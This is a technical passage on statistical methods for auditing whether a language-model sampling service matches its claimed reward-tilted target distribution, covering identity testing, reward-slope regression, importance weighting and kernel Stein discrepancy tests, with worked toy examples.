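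The exponent is proportional to both length and entropy per token. At 1 nat per token, the square root is about 150 for 10 tokens, 22,000 for 20 and 3.3 million for 30. It is also about 3.3 million for 100 tokens at 0.3 nats each. Such a test is therefore realistic for a sentence, or for a longer answer with little freedom in its wording.

The √N estimate is pessimistic partly because it treats all outcomes as equally likely. In *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, Valiant and Valiant worked out how the sample size depends on the known distribution p. They replace √N with the 2/3-norm, (Σ p_i^(2/3))^(3/2), computed after removing the most likely outcome and also the rarest outcomes, whose total probability can be up to roughly ε. This norm equals √N when p is uniform over N outcomes and is smaller for any other distribution on them.

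Their test is simple to state. If outcome i appears X_i times in k samples, the auditor adds up

((X_i − k p_i)² − X_i) / p_i^(2/3)

over the outcomes not set aside, and rejects if the sum is too large. The auditor also rejects if too many samples land among the rare outcomes. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides by p_i instead, which gives rare outcomes so much influence that the test can need more samples than learning the whole distribution would.

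The improvement is large for a factual question where one answer has 99.5% of the probability. At ε = 0.1, almost nothing remains after the trimming, and the number of outputs required falls to order 1/ε. The improvement is slight for open-ended text. A response of 100 tokens with 1 nat of entropy each already behaves much like a uniform choice among e^100 responses, so the exponent stays close to 50.

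This count is pessimistic mainly because the test must catch every departure of size ε, including one scattered over individual responses with no describable pattern. The samplers in the previous section have cruder faults, producing the wrong mix of openings or too few high-reward responses. Checking for one such fault can take tens or hundreds of outputs, but passing that check gives no evidence about the others. Computing the statistic above also requires exact values of p_i, and therefore of Z.

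### Accepting near misses

Almost no practical sampler matches its target exactly. In the two-token example, soft best-of-10 is 0.040 away from its target. With enough outputs, a test of exact equality would reject it, even if the provider had claimed only to be within 0.05. A tolerant test avoids this because it must accept any sampler within ε₁ of the target and reject any that is at least ε₂ away.

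Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, found what this costs. Apart from a possible factor of log N, the sample size is

√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂²

When ε₁ = 0, the second term vanishes and the requirement is the usual √N. When ε₁ is half of ε₂, the requirement is of order N/log N, not far short of the number of outcomes. For 20 tokens at 1 nat each, ignoring the dependence on ε₂, this raises the number of outputs needed from 22,000 to about 24 million. For 100 tokens, the number is around 3 × 10^41. The requirement stays at order √N only if the tolerance ε₁ is no more than about 1/√N, which is 0.00005 in the 20-token case.

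The jump arises because repeated outputs can reveal a departure from the uniform distribution without showing its size. If the distribution is uniform, the expected number of matching pairs is known, so a test for exact equality can reject on any clear excess. A tolerant test has to decide how large the departure is, and departures of different sizes can produce the same excess. With a million equally likely responses, moving 0.05% of the probability to a single response adds as many expected matches as a departure of 0.25 spread over all of them. An auditor would notice one response recurring, but other cases are harder to distinguish. To prove their lower bound, Canonne and colleagues construct distributions close to uniform and others far from it whose low-order moments agree, so that both kinds produce nearly the same pattern of pairs, triples and so on.

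Predictable prompts help here too, since Canonne and colleagues also give a version of the bound for a specific known distribution. Comparing two unknown distributions, such as those of a service and a reference implementation observed only through whole outputs, is harder than comparing one with a known target. Even without tolerance, it takes order N^(2/3) samples when N is large, or about 10^29 for the 100-token case.

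These results assume a finite list of outcomes, whereas text has no fixed maximum length. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, extend them to strings. They choose a length cutoff θ that strings from the known distribution exceed with probability less than ε/3, discard longer samples, and run a tolerant test on the rest. The number of outcomes is k = V^(θ+1) for an alphabet of V symbols, and the sample size is of order √k/ε² + k/log k. With two symbols and a cutoff of 20, k/log k is about 144,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a cutoff of three tokens, it is about 2 × 10^18. They acknowledge that the method suits only small alphabets and distributions in which long strings quickly become rare.

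*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes the same kind of test for a black-box language model, using a weighted automaton (a finite-state machine whose transitions carry weights) as the known reference. A neural model tilted by a neural reward is not a weighted automaton. Agarwal and colleagues prove that simple string distributions can approximate any string distribution arbitrarily closely, but their proof starts from a finite list of strings that together have nearly all the probability. For the 100-token response, that list has about e^100 entries.

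### Asking for one token at a time

The exponential sample requirement applies to an auditor who can only draw whole responses. With conditional access, the auditor fixes part of a response and the sampler draws the rest from its own conditional distribution. In the weakest version that Blanca and colleagues study, the auditor fixes every token except one.

Their test draws a whole response from the sampler, picks a position at random, resamples the token there many times with all the others held fixed, and compares the results with the target's probabilities for that position. It repeats this for many responses and rejects if any comparison fails badly enough. For this to work, a large overall departure must show up in such single-token comparisons. The property that guarantees it is approximate tensorization of entropy. A target has this property with constant C if, for every other distribution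 q,

KL(q || target) ≤ C × (sum over positions of the average KL at that position, given all the other tokens)

C is 1 when the tokens are independent and grows as they depend on one another more strongly. For token-by-token reweighting in the two-token example, the left side is 0.053 nats. On the right side, the first position contributes 0.040 nats and the second contributes nothing, because its conditional probabilities are correct. C must therefore be at least 1.3 for this target.

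Blanca and colleagues prove that, when C is a constant, about n/ε queries are enough for responses of n tokens, where ε is now a KL divergence. The auditor must be able to compute the target's conditional probabilities, which must never fall below some minimum. They also prove that this many queries are necessary, apart from logarithmic factors. A total variation distance of 0.158 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.05, so n/ε is 2,000 for 100 tokens. Logarithmic factors and rare tokens could multiply that by hundreds or thousands, but it would remain far below 10^21.

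Without tensorization the guarantee no longer holds, and a fast test may be impossible. One example is the class of antiferromagnetic Ising models, in which each point of a network is plus or minus and neighbours tend to differ. When that tendency is weak, tensorization holds and the test is efficient. When it is strong enough for distant points to influence one another, Blanca and colleagues show that no polynomial-time test exists for the class unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few researchers believe. The obstacle is computing time, so more samples would not remove it.

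Text probably violates the condition because changing one word almost never turns a refusal into an answer. If a target refuses a request half the time and otherwise complies, while a sampler refuses 90% of the time, their output distributions are at least 0.4 apart. The single-token comparisons would still show practically no difference.

*Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) covers this kind of mixture. It assumes that each component satisfies tensorization and that the auditor knows every component and its weight. The test keeps the single-token comparisons, then assigns each whole output to a component at random, in proportion to how likely each component is to have produced it, and compares the resulting shares with the known weights. For ten components, the rarest with a weight of 1%, and a KL divergence of 0.05,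 this adds about 300 outputs, ignoring constants. For text, the assignment might be easy, since a classifier can usually recognise a refusal, but the component weights are hard to obtain. The target's share of refusals is the sum of base probability times weight over every refusal, divided by Z, and the auditor has neither that sum nor Z.

### Fixing the beginning

An auditor with prefix access, who chooses the opening and lets the sampler continue, doesn't need tensorization. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses is exactly the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, with the prefixes drawn from the sampler. Blanca and colleagues use this to build a test that again needs about n/ε queries, provided the auditor can compute or closely approximate the target's next-token probabilities and no possible token is too rare. In their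 analysis, estimating the divergence instead of testing for equality takes far more queries, about n⁴/ε⁴, or 1.6 × 10^13 in the 100-token example.

Estimating total variation distance takes far fewer queries. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that estimates it to within ε using about n²K/ε² queries, where n is the response length in tokens and K is the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix. If each query returns all the next-token probabilities, n/ε² queries are enough, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The auditor draws about 1/ε² whole responses, uses the next-token probabilities to compute how likely each response is under both distributions, and averages a function of the ratio. For n = 100, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give 80 million and 40,000 queries, ignoring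 constants and logarithms. Because this method estimates the distance, the auditor can accept distributions close to the target without the number of queries rising to N/log N.

Price and colleagues consider two copies of a model running on different software, both of which the auditor can query. If a sampler returns tokens but no probabilities, estimating the probability of even one response takes many queries. Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, shows that estimating it to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes on the order of n²/ε² prefix queries for a string of n binary symbols, and that no algorithm can do better. For 100 symbols and 10% accuracy, that is about a million queries per string.

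### Where the target and the service part ways

Each of these tests compares a quantity obtained from the sampler with the same quantity computed from the target. An auditor can rarely get both when the sampler is a deployed service and the target is reward-tilted.

| Question | From the service | From the target |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a whole response | Available | Probability known only up to Z |
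| Continue from a chosen prefix | Sometimes available | Needs the average weight of all completions |
| Redraw one token, given all the others | Unavailable | Computable, because Z cancels |
| Choose between two given responses | Unavailable | Computable, because Z cancels |

Some services may let a caller write the opening of a response, called a prefix. To find the target's next-token probabilities after that prefix, the auditor would need the quantity that a twist function estimates, for every plausible next token. Averaging the weights of base-model completions approximates it. In the two-token example, about 4,800 completions after A reduce the typical error to 1%. That number grows with the variance of the weights relative to their squared mean, so if one completion in a million holds most of the weight, the auditor needs many millions for each candidate token. Anyone who could do this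 with little compute could also sample from the target one token at a time, and would hardly need the provider's method.

For single tokens, the auditor can calculate the target's conditional probabilities but has difficulty measuring the service's. Given that a response ends in B, the target puts A first with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 1.00), or 1/6. The same calculation is possible for real text, but it is laborious because it requires a base-model probability and a reward for each candidate token. The service writes from left to right, so it cannot redraw a token to fit the text after it, and prompting it to fill in a blank would draw from a different distribution. The auditor could wait for outputs that agree in every position but one. This works for two tokens, where token-by-token reweighting would put A first in 28% of the outputs ending in B, but matching outputs of 100 tokens would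 be too rare, as exact repeats are.

An auditor with access to every step of a token-level method needs no queries to compute both sets of single-token probabilities. But that much access also allows more direct measurements of the distance, which do not depend on tensorization.

The theorems require the distribution of the sampler's ordinary outputs, restricted to those that begin with a given prefix. A service that accepts a prefix may not sample from this distribution. A best-of-n service, for example, will normally generate n continuations of the prefix and return the best. In the two-token example with n = 3, 33.2% of the ordinary outputs that begin with A end in B, but fixing A as the prefix lowers this to 27.1%. Fixing B as the prefix raises the share that end in B from 81.7% to 87.5%. The results differ because ordinary best-of-n can compare responses that begin with A against responses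 that begin with B, whereas with a fixed prefix all the candidates begin with the same token.

This is enough to make an audit overstate the sampler's distance from its target. An auditor who took first-token frequencies from ordinary outputs and second-token frequencies from continuations would reconstruct a distribution 0.064 from the target, although the real sampler is only 0.025 away. Methods that resample or revise several candidates can have the same problem, because fixing the prefix changes which candidates they consider.

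An auditor can use this discrepancy to test for exact sampling. If a sampler draws exactly from the tilted target for any prompt and prefix, its continuations of a prefix will have the same distribution whether the auditor supplies the prefix or the sampler generates it, because fixing the opening of a tilted distribution leaves the base model's continuations tilted by the same reward. For a short prefix that occurs often in ordinary outputs, the auditor can check this without knowing Z or even the reward, and a mismatch rules out exact sampling. A match is only weak evidence for it, because token-by-token reweighting would also pass, since its continuations from A are the same whether the auditor or the sampler chose the A.

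## What do the rewards and lengths of the outputs reveal?

An auditor with only a few hundred outputs can still check a lot by reducing each one to a single number, such as its reward or length, and examining the distribution of those numbers. The reward is a good place to start because the tilted target implies an exact prediction about it, which the auditor can test without Z.

### A straight line in the reward

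Take all the responses that have the same reward s. The target multiplies each one's base probability by the same factor, exp(s/beta)/Z, so their combined share grows by that factor too. Taking logarithms gives a relation that Faria and Smith derive in an appendix:

log(target's share at reward s / base model's share at reward s) = s/beta − log Z

The log ratio plotted against the reward is a straight line with slope 1/beta, and the unknown Z affects only its height. The factor is the same for every response with reward s, so the relative proportions of those responses match the base model's. An auditor can therefore check the slope and whether outputs with a given reward are distributed like base-model responses with that reward. A sampler that meets both conditions exactly is sampling from the target.

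In the two-token example, 30% of base-model responses end in B, compared with 63.2% under the target. The log ratio of target to base probability is 0.744 for responses ending in B and −0.642 for the rest. These values differ by 1.386, as do the rewards, so the slope is 1. Token-by-token reweighting has a slope of 0.77. It also fails the second check, since 28% of its outputs ending in B start with A, compared with 17% for the base model. Its KL divergence from the target is 0.053 nats, of which 0.013 comes from the wrong distribution of rewards and 0.040 from the wrong mix of responses within each reward level.

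Best-of-3 has a slope of 1.08 and passes the second check perfectly. Any method that picks among complete base-model draws using only their rewards also passes the second check perfectly, so only the first check can detect such a method.

### Fitting the line

To estimate the slope, the auditor scores a sample of outputs and a sample of base-model responses, pools them, and fits a logistic regression that predicts which sample a response came from based on its reward. *Comparing two samples by penalized logistic regression* (Fokianos, 2008) analyses this method. The fitted coefficient on the reward estimates 1/beta, and the intercept absorbs Z and the sizes of the two samples. A Wald test divides the gap between the fitted and claimed slopes by its standard error and rejects the claim at the 5% level if the result is above about 2 or below about -2. The rewards need not follow any particular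 distribution, as *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (2026) points out for the same model.

Adding the squared reward to the regression tests whether the line bends. If it does, the outputs do not follow a tilt by this reward at any strength. A straight line with the wrong slope suggests a different beta, or a model already trained towards the same reward, because successive tilts add up. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows that tilts add up in this way for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the tilted target.

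### Same mean, different distribution

Suppose the base model's rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a provider advertises 1/beta = 9 but runs best-of-8. At reward u, the target's reward density is then proportional to exp(9u), and the reward density of best-of-8 is 8u^7.

| | Target | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Standard deviation | 0.111 | 0.099 |
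| Slope of the log ratio at reward 0.5 | 9 | 14 |
| Slope of the log ratio at reward 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Share of rewards below 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Among 1,300 outputs, about 14 should have a reward below 0.5 if they come from the target, but only about 5 if they come from best-of-8. With that difference, a test at the usual 5% level would reject best-of-8 about 80% of the time. Comparing mean rewards would require about six million outputs for the same power, so an auditor who saw only the mean reward would miss the substitution.

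The mean is even less informative if the provider can choose beta after sampling. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) proves that the target's mean reward rises continuously with 1/beta, from the base model's mean towards the highest available reward. The provider can therefore match any mean in that range by choosing the right beta, however the sampler produced the outputs.

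*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with the fraction of base-model responses that it beats. If no two responses tie, these ranks are evenly spread for any base model and any reward, so assuming evenly spread rewards is less artificial than it seems. The density of best-of-n outputs at rank u is then always nu^(n−1). An auditor could look for that pattern, but would need many base draws to estimate the ranks. With 100 draws per prompt, the number used in the paper's experiments, the error bound at 95% confidence is 0.136. A response with an estimated rank of 0.5 could have a true rank anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64, and in the example above the target's share below that true rank could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.8%. Reducing the error bound to 0.01 takes about 18,000 draws per prompt.

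The tilted target has no such universal pattern, because its ranks depend on how the raw rewards are distributed. If the raw rewards follow a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the mean by σ²/beta and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Best-of-n narrows the distribution, as Faria and Smith note, and for n = 8 the standard deviation is 0.61σ. About 20 outputs would be enough to detect that difference, compared with 1,300 in the evenly spread case.

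Real rewards may not follow a single Gaussian. When Faria and Smith scored 1,024 base-model responses to each of nine school maths problems, the rewards formed two humps, each roughly Gaussian. Tilting moves each hump by its own variance divided by beta and changes the humps' relative sizes, so the overall width can change even when the sampler is correct. The auditor should therefore estimate the expected width from base-model responses.

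### Comparing responses with equal rewards

The second check is harder to carry out because a neural reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that if the quantity held fixed (here the reward) is continuous and the auditor assumes nothing else about the distributions, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect any departure more than 5% of the time.

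One such assumption is that responses with similar rewards are similarly distributed, which lets the auditor group them into reward bands. But wide bands can make a correct sampler fail the audit. With 1/beta = 9, the target's weight rises by a factor of 2.5 across a band 0.1 wide, so a correct sampler's outputs fall near the top of the band more often than base-model responses do. Across a band 0.01 wide, the weight rises by only 9%.

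Reweighting removes the need for the bands. Lee and colleagues weight one sample by the ratio of the two reward densities and then compare the whole samples, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) also uses a classifier of almost any kind, including a neural network, to estimate the ratio. An auditor who estimates the ratio from the outputs' rewards tests only the mix of responses at each reward, but using exp(r/beta), as the claim implies, tests the slope as well. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) gives a permutation test for this situation, in which the claim fixes the ratio of two densities up to an unknown constant.

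Comparing base log-probabilities within a reward level can reveal a provider who has also lowered the temperature. For the combined target of Wang and colleagues, which raises the base probability to a power alpha and then tilts by the reward, the log ratio becomes

(alpha − 1) × log p0(y|x) + r(x,y)/beta − log Z*

where Z* is this target's own normalising constant. A regression on both the reward and the base log-probability would estimate the two coefficients separately. Under the plain tilted target, the first should be zero.

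### Lengths, openings and refusals

Other summaries don't have a formula like the straight line, but the auditor can often estimate their averages under the target by importance weighting. This means drawing responses y_1, ..., y_m from the base model, giving each the weight w_i = exp(r(x,y_i)/beta), and computing

(w_1 f(y_1) + ... + w_m f(y_m)) / (w_1 + ... + w_m)

where f is the summary, such as the number of tokens, or 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Z cancels. Length, first token and refusal rate need only base-model draws and the reward model (plus some way to recognise a refusal). The average base log-probability also needs access to the base model's probabilities. The average log-probability under the target itself contains log Z, so this formula alone cannot provide it.

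The number of outputs needed to distinguish token-by-token reweighting from the two-token target depends heavily on the summary used. The next table gives the approximate number for each summary at the 5% level and 80% power.

| Summary | Target | Sampler | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share starting with A | 0.342 | 0.500 | 75 |
| Share starting with A, among those ending in B | 0.167 | 0.278 | 180 |
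| Share ending in B (the reward) | 0.632 | 0.554 | 310 |
| Average base log-probability | −1.416 | −1.430 | 16,000 |
| Length in tokens | 2 | 2 | No number is enough |

The average log-probability is almost useless here because the sampler produces both the most likely response, AA, and the least likely, AB, too often, and the two errors nearly cancel. Length is uninformative here only because every response has two tokens. In real text, it can reveal the bias towards long responses that QAlign has without its length ratio. If the target's lengths averaged 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, outputs from the chain without the ratio would average 250 tokens, and about 30 independent outputs would be enough to detect the difference. Length is also worth checking separately because some Stein discrepancy tests, discussed in the next section, cannot detect errors in it.

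Importance weighting can miss the service's error when the service runs soft best-of-n. Soft best-of-n chooses among its n draws by the same weights, so its average for any summary equals the average estimate an auditor would get from n base draws. If both use eight draws, the auditor's estimates will agree with the service on average, even if both are far from the target. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the relative shortfall in mean reward by M/(M + n), where M is one less than the ratio of the largest possible weight to the average weight. In the example with 1/beta = 9, M is 8, so the bound is 50% for eight draws and 0.8% for a thousand. The auditor should therefore use many more draws than the service does.

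### When the base model rarely reaches high rewards

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of base draws needed is roughly exp(KL(target || base model)) if the log weights do not vary too widely. One of its examples is in effect a reward-tilted target. The base model flips 100 fair coins, the reward is the number of heads, and 1/beta is 0.847, so the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The formula gives about 3,700 draws, though the spread of the log weights could change that by a factor of about 50 either way.

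With 1,000 draws, the highest number of heads will typically be about 66. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest value in the sample, so the auditor would estimate the target's mean reward at 66 or less when it is 70. The auditor would then think a correct sampler overshoots its target, and might pass one that falls short. The logistic regression has a similar problem when every output scores higher than every base-model response, because no finite slope fits best. Fokianos adds a penalty that always produces an estimate, but in this case the penalty largely determines the estimate's size.

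The estimated standard deviation, the usual warning sign, is unreliable too. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's simulation of the coin example, it stayed fairly small from one draw to a million and misrepresented the actual error. They suggest trusting the estimate only if the heaviest draw's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. They also give a case where this fails, which has a close parallel in text. Suppose the base model refuses once in 10,000 responses, the target refuses half the time, and all other responses have equal rewards. A thousand base draws will probably contain no refusals, so the weights will all be equal and the heaviest will hold 0.1% of the total. The auditor would conclude, with apparent confidence, that the target never refuses.

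Long responses are not necessarily a problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the target to the base model cannot exceed 1/beta. The formula therefore gives at most exp(1/beta) draws for any response length, or about 22,000 when beta = 0.1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) warns that accuracy may improve slowly past the threshold, because the error term it derives from the theorem shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of draws.

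For the power distribution, the weight is the base probability raised to the power alpha − 1, and the KL divergence typically grows with length. If every token is a choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and alpha is 2, the formula gives about 760 draws for 100 tokens and 6 × 10^28 for 1,000 tokens, which is far too many for any auditor to estimate the target's refusal rate this way.

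An auditor who cannot reach the high rewards can still test the slope where the two samples overlap, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. In the coin example, about 2.8% of base draws and 15% of correct outputs have between 60 and 65 heads. A wrong slope in that range is evidence against the claim, but a correct one leaves the other 85% of outputs untested.

### What passing leaves open

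Two distributions can agree on every summary in an audit and still differ. Suppose a sampler for the two-token example produces AA with probability 0.342, BA with 0.026 and BB with 0.632, and never produces AB. The proportion of its outputs that start with A matches the target's exactly, as does the proportion that end in B, so neither check would detect a problem however many outputs were drawn. Yet its total variation distance from the target is 0.211, larger than the 0.158 of token-by-token reweighting. Comparing outputs within reward levels would reveal the difference, because none of the sampler's outputs ending in B start with A. For long text, any manageable list of summaries can miss far more such differences.

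A failed check is more informative, because a difference in the share of outputs with some property is a lower bound on the total variation distance. In the best-of-8 example, the shares of rewards below 0.5 differ by 0.007, so the distance is at least 0.007. The largest difference for any range of rewards is 0.038, for rewards between about 0.64 and 0.93. This equals the full distance because best-of-n differs from the target only in how often it produces each reward.

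Checking more summaries raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level will reject a perfect sampler 64% of the time. A stricter threshold for each check, such as 0.25%, lowers that rate to about 5%. A published list of summaries also lets a provider adjust the outputs to match it. An auditor can make this harder by training a classifier to distinguish half of the outputs from an equally large reweighted sample of base-model responses, then testing it on the other half. The provider cannot know in advance which summary the classifier will learn, but the classifier can still miss differences.

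## Can a Stein discrepancy test text against its target?

Estimating the target's averages from weighted base-model draws is unreliable when the base model rarely reaches high rewards. A Stein discrepancy avoids this problem by using functions whose average under the target is zero. The auditor averages these functions over the service's finished outputs and rejects the claim if the results are too far from zero. The test needs only those outputs, the base model's probabilities and the reward model, with no draws from the target or the base model.

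Charles Stein introduced the method to measure the error in the central limit theorem (Liu, Mackey and Oates, *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, 2026). *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) helped turn it into a test for models whose normalising constant nobody can compute.

### Functions with a known average

For continuous data, the usual construction uses the gradient of the log density. Z only adds a constant to the log density, so it has no effect on the gradient. Text has no such gradient, because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, instead compare each response with slightly edited versions of itself. They start from any test function f, such as one that equals 1 if a response begins with B and 0 otherwise,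 and transform it with the Zanella-Stein operator:

(T f)(y) = sum over neighbours y′ of g(target(y′)/target(y)) × (f(y′) − f(y))

The neighbours of y are the responses reachable from it by one allowed edit. For a reward-tilted target, the ratio inside g is p0(y′|x)/p0(y|x) × exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/beta), so Z cancels.

The balancing function g must satisfy g(t) = t × g(1/t). Baum and colleagues mostly use the Barker function, g(t) = t/(1 + t), which gives each edit the weight target(y′)/(target(y) + target(y′)). The condition on g means that swapping y and y′ does not change target(y) × g(target(y′)/target(y)). In the average over the target, the term for editing y into y′ therefore cancels the term for editing y′ back into y, so the average is zero for any f.

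The table applies this to the two-token example. In the fourth column, the only allowed edit replaces the last token, and f is 1 for responses that end in B. In the fifth, the only allowed edit replaces the first token, and f is 1 for responses that begin with B. For example, replacing the last token of AA gives AB. This edit has a weight of 0.20/(0.45 + 0.20), or 0.308, and raises f by 1.

| Response | Target | Token-by-token reweighting | T f, last-token edits | T f, first-token edits |
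|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.237 | 0.346 | 0.308 | 0.357 |
| AB | 0.105 | 0.154 | −0.692 | 0.833 |
| BA | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.800 | −0.643 |
| BB | 0.526 | 0.400 | −0.200 | −0.167 |
| Average under the target | | | 0 | 0 |
| Average under the sampler | | | 0 | 0.121 |

With last-token edits, the sampler's average is zero for every f, because its second token has the correct distribution given the first. The sampler is 0.158 away from the target in total variation distance, but the test cannot detect this error with any number of outputs. With first-token edits, the average is 0.121, and about 95 outputs are enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Counting first tokens takes only about 75 outputs, but the auditor has to know that the correct share of A is 0.342, which requires Z or an estimate of it.

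### From one function to a test

A single test function can miss a fault. The previous section described a sampler that never produces AB but matches the target's share of responses starting with A and its share ending in B. Both functions in the table average zero under that sampler. Using edits to either token, a function that is 1/2 for AB and BA and −1/2 for AA and BB averages 0.421 under the same sampler.

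The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the largest average that any function in a chosen class can reach. The auditor defines the class by choosing a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two responses are. The class then consists of weighted combinations of similarities to particular responses, with a limit on their overall size. The search for the worst function has an exact solution, so the auditor never has to carry it out. The squared discrepancy is the average, over pairs of independent outputs y and z, of

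h(y, z) = sum over neighbours y′ and z′ of g(target(y′)/target(y)) × g(target(z′)/target(z)) × [k(y′, z′) + k(y, z) − k(y, z′) − k(y′, z)]

If k is 1 for identical responses and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy is 0.121 for token-by-token reweighting and 0.421 for the sampler that never produces AB. Their total variation distances from the target are 0.158 and 0.211, so the second sampler's discrepancy is more than three times as large although its distance is only a third larger. An auditor can therefore use the discrepancy to test whether the distance is zero, but not to report how large it is.

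With n outputs, the auditor estimates the squared discrepancy by averaging h over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different outputs. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic. It fluctuates around zero if the outputs follow the target, and the auditor needs to know how large a value chance alone could produce. Baum and colleagues describe two ways to set that threshold:

- The parametric bootstrap draws many fresh sets of n responses from the target, computes the statistic for each set, and takes the 95th percentile.
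- The wild bootstrap reuses the outputs. In each round it draws random whole-number weights W_1, ..., W_n that add up to n, multiplies each h(y_i, y_j) by (W_i − 1)(W_j − 1), and averages again. The threshold is the 95th percentile over many rounds.

Most auditors of a reward-tilted target can use only the wild bootstrap, because the parametric bootstrap needs draws from the target, and obtaining those draws is the original problem. The wild bootstrap's false-alarm rate is correct only as n grows, and Baum and colleagues warn that it may not suit small samples. Most of their experiments used the parametric version, so those results provide little evidence about false alarms in a real audit with 30 outputs. Both versions also assume independent outputs, so neither suits successive states of one QAlign chain. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (Gao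 and Arias-Castro, 2026) provides software that handles serial dependence, but it relies on gradients.

### Which edits to allow

The edits need two properties. The first is symmetry, which means that if one edit turns y into y′, another must turn y′ back into y. Symmetry alone keeps the average under the target at zero, so allowing only a few kinds of edit reduces the test's power but does not cause false alarms.

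The second property is connection, meaning that a chain of edits must lead from every possible response to every other. Last-token edits in the two-token example fail this condition because they link AA with AB and BA with BB but never link one pair to the other. Any sampler with the right proportions within each pair therefore passes, even if it splits its samples wrongly between the pairs. The kernel must also be rich enough to represent every difference between distributions.

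Earlier Stein tests assumed data of a fixed size, but Baum and colleagues wanted to test sequences of any length. Their simplest set of edits adds, deletes or replaces the last symbol. It connects all sequences, because deletions can shorten any sequence and additions can build any other. For text, this connection is weak in practice, because the path from one long answer to another with a different opening passes through answers cut off mid-sentence, which a base model almost never produces. Editing only the end also makes little use of the evidence that builds up along a sequence, so Baum and colleagues allow insertions, deletions and replacements at up to J positions counted from the end, or anywhere in the sequence.

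### Where the test works

In their first experiment, the target is a random walk around a circle of eight symbols. It moves one step left or right with equal probability and stops with probability 1/20 after each step. The sampler does the same, except that at one of the symbols it stays put with a probability of at most 1/4. When that probability is 1/4, about 1 step in 32 is wrong, or roughly 19 steps in the 30 sequences tested. The Stein test, with edits allowed anywhere in the sequence, rejected this sampler more often than two alternatives. One compared the outputs with 100 draws from the target using maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance between two samples. The other was a likelihood-ratio test against all simple Markov chains. Only a likelihood-ratio test that was given the faulty distribution did better.

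The next comparison covered 12 artificial cases. For five of them, the table gives the share of trials in which the test rejected the sampler. The test used a kernel that counts the short runs of symbols two sequences share.

| Fault in the sampler | Sequences | Last-symbol edits | Edits anywhere | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk that sometimes pauses | 8 | 0.130 | 1.000 | 0.595 |
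| Different transition probabilities | 8 | 0.040 | 0.907 | 0.670 |
| Random walk that reverses direction instead of continuing | 8 | 0.220 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Wrong distribution of the first symbol | 30 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Wrong distribution of lengths | 30 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.690 |

Allowing edits at any position gives the test far more power when the fault recurs throughout a sequence, because each position adds evidence. In a separate experiment with only eight sequences, power rose as the sequences got longer. The number of replacement symbols mattered much less. Limiting each replacement to nearby symbols on the circle had no notable effect on power, which suggests that someone auditing text could try a few tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary. However, the largest alphabet in these cases had only 30 symbols.

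Another experiment used a target with the same mathematical form as a reward-tilted one, known only through a score for each whole sequence. The score rewarded repeated symbols, and the samplers gave repetition slightly too much or too little weight. The Stein test outperformed maximum mean discrepancy across the whole range of weights.

### Wrong lengths and wrong openings

In the length experiment, the target and sampler use the same transition probabilities, but the target's sequences average 8 symbols and the sampler's average between 8 and 20. The Stein test never detected the mismatch more often than its false-alarm rate, because a single edit changes a sequence's probability by a similar factor under both distributions. Adding one symbol multiplies the probability by 0.875 when the average length is 8 and by 0.95 when it is 20, apart from a factor for the symbol itself, which is the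 same in both. The two length factors differ by less than 9%, and the large difference between the length distributions appears only after many insertions.

QAlign without its length ratio would produce an even fainter signal, because it would favour a 201-token response over a 200-token one by an extra 0.5%. Baum and colleagues recommend a separate classical test for anyone who cares about length, which needs few outputs.

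The wrong-first-symbol case receives less attention in their paper but matters more for decoding methods, because token-level guidance typically produces this fault. In the experiment, two of the ten symbols should open 20% of the sequences but open 60%. With 30 sequences and edits allowed at any position, the Stein test rejected this sampler 5% of the time, no more often than chance. An auditor who knew the 20% figure could instead reject the sampler when 11 or more of the 30 sequences open with one of those two symbols. This would catch the fault more than 99% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%.

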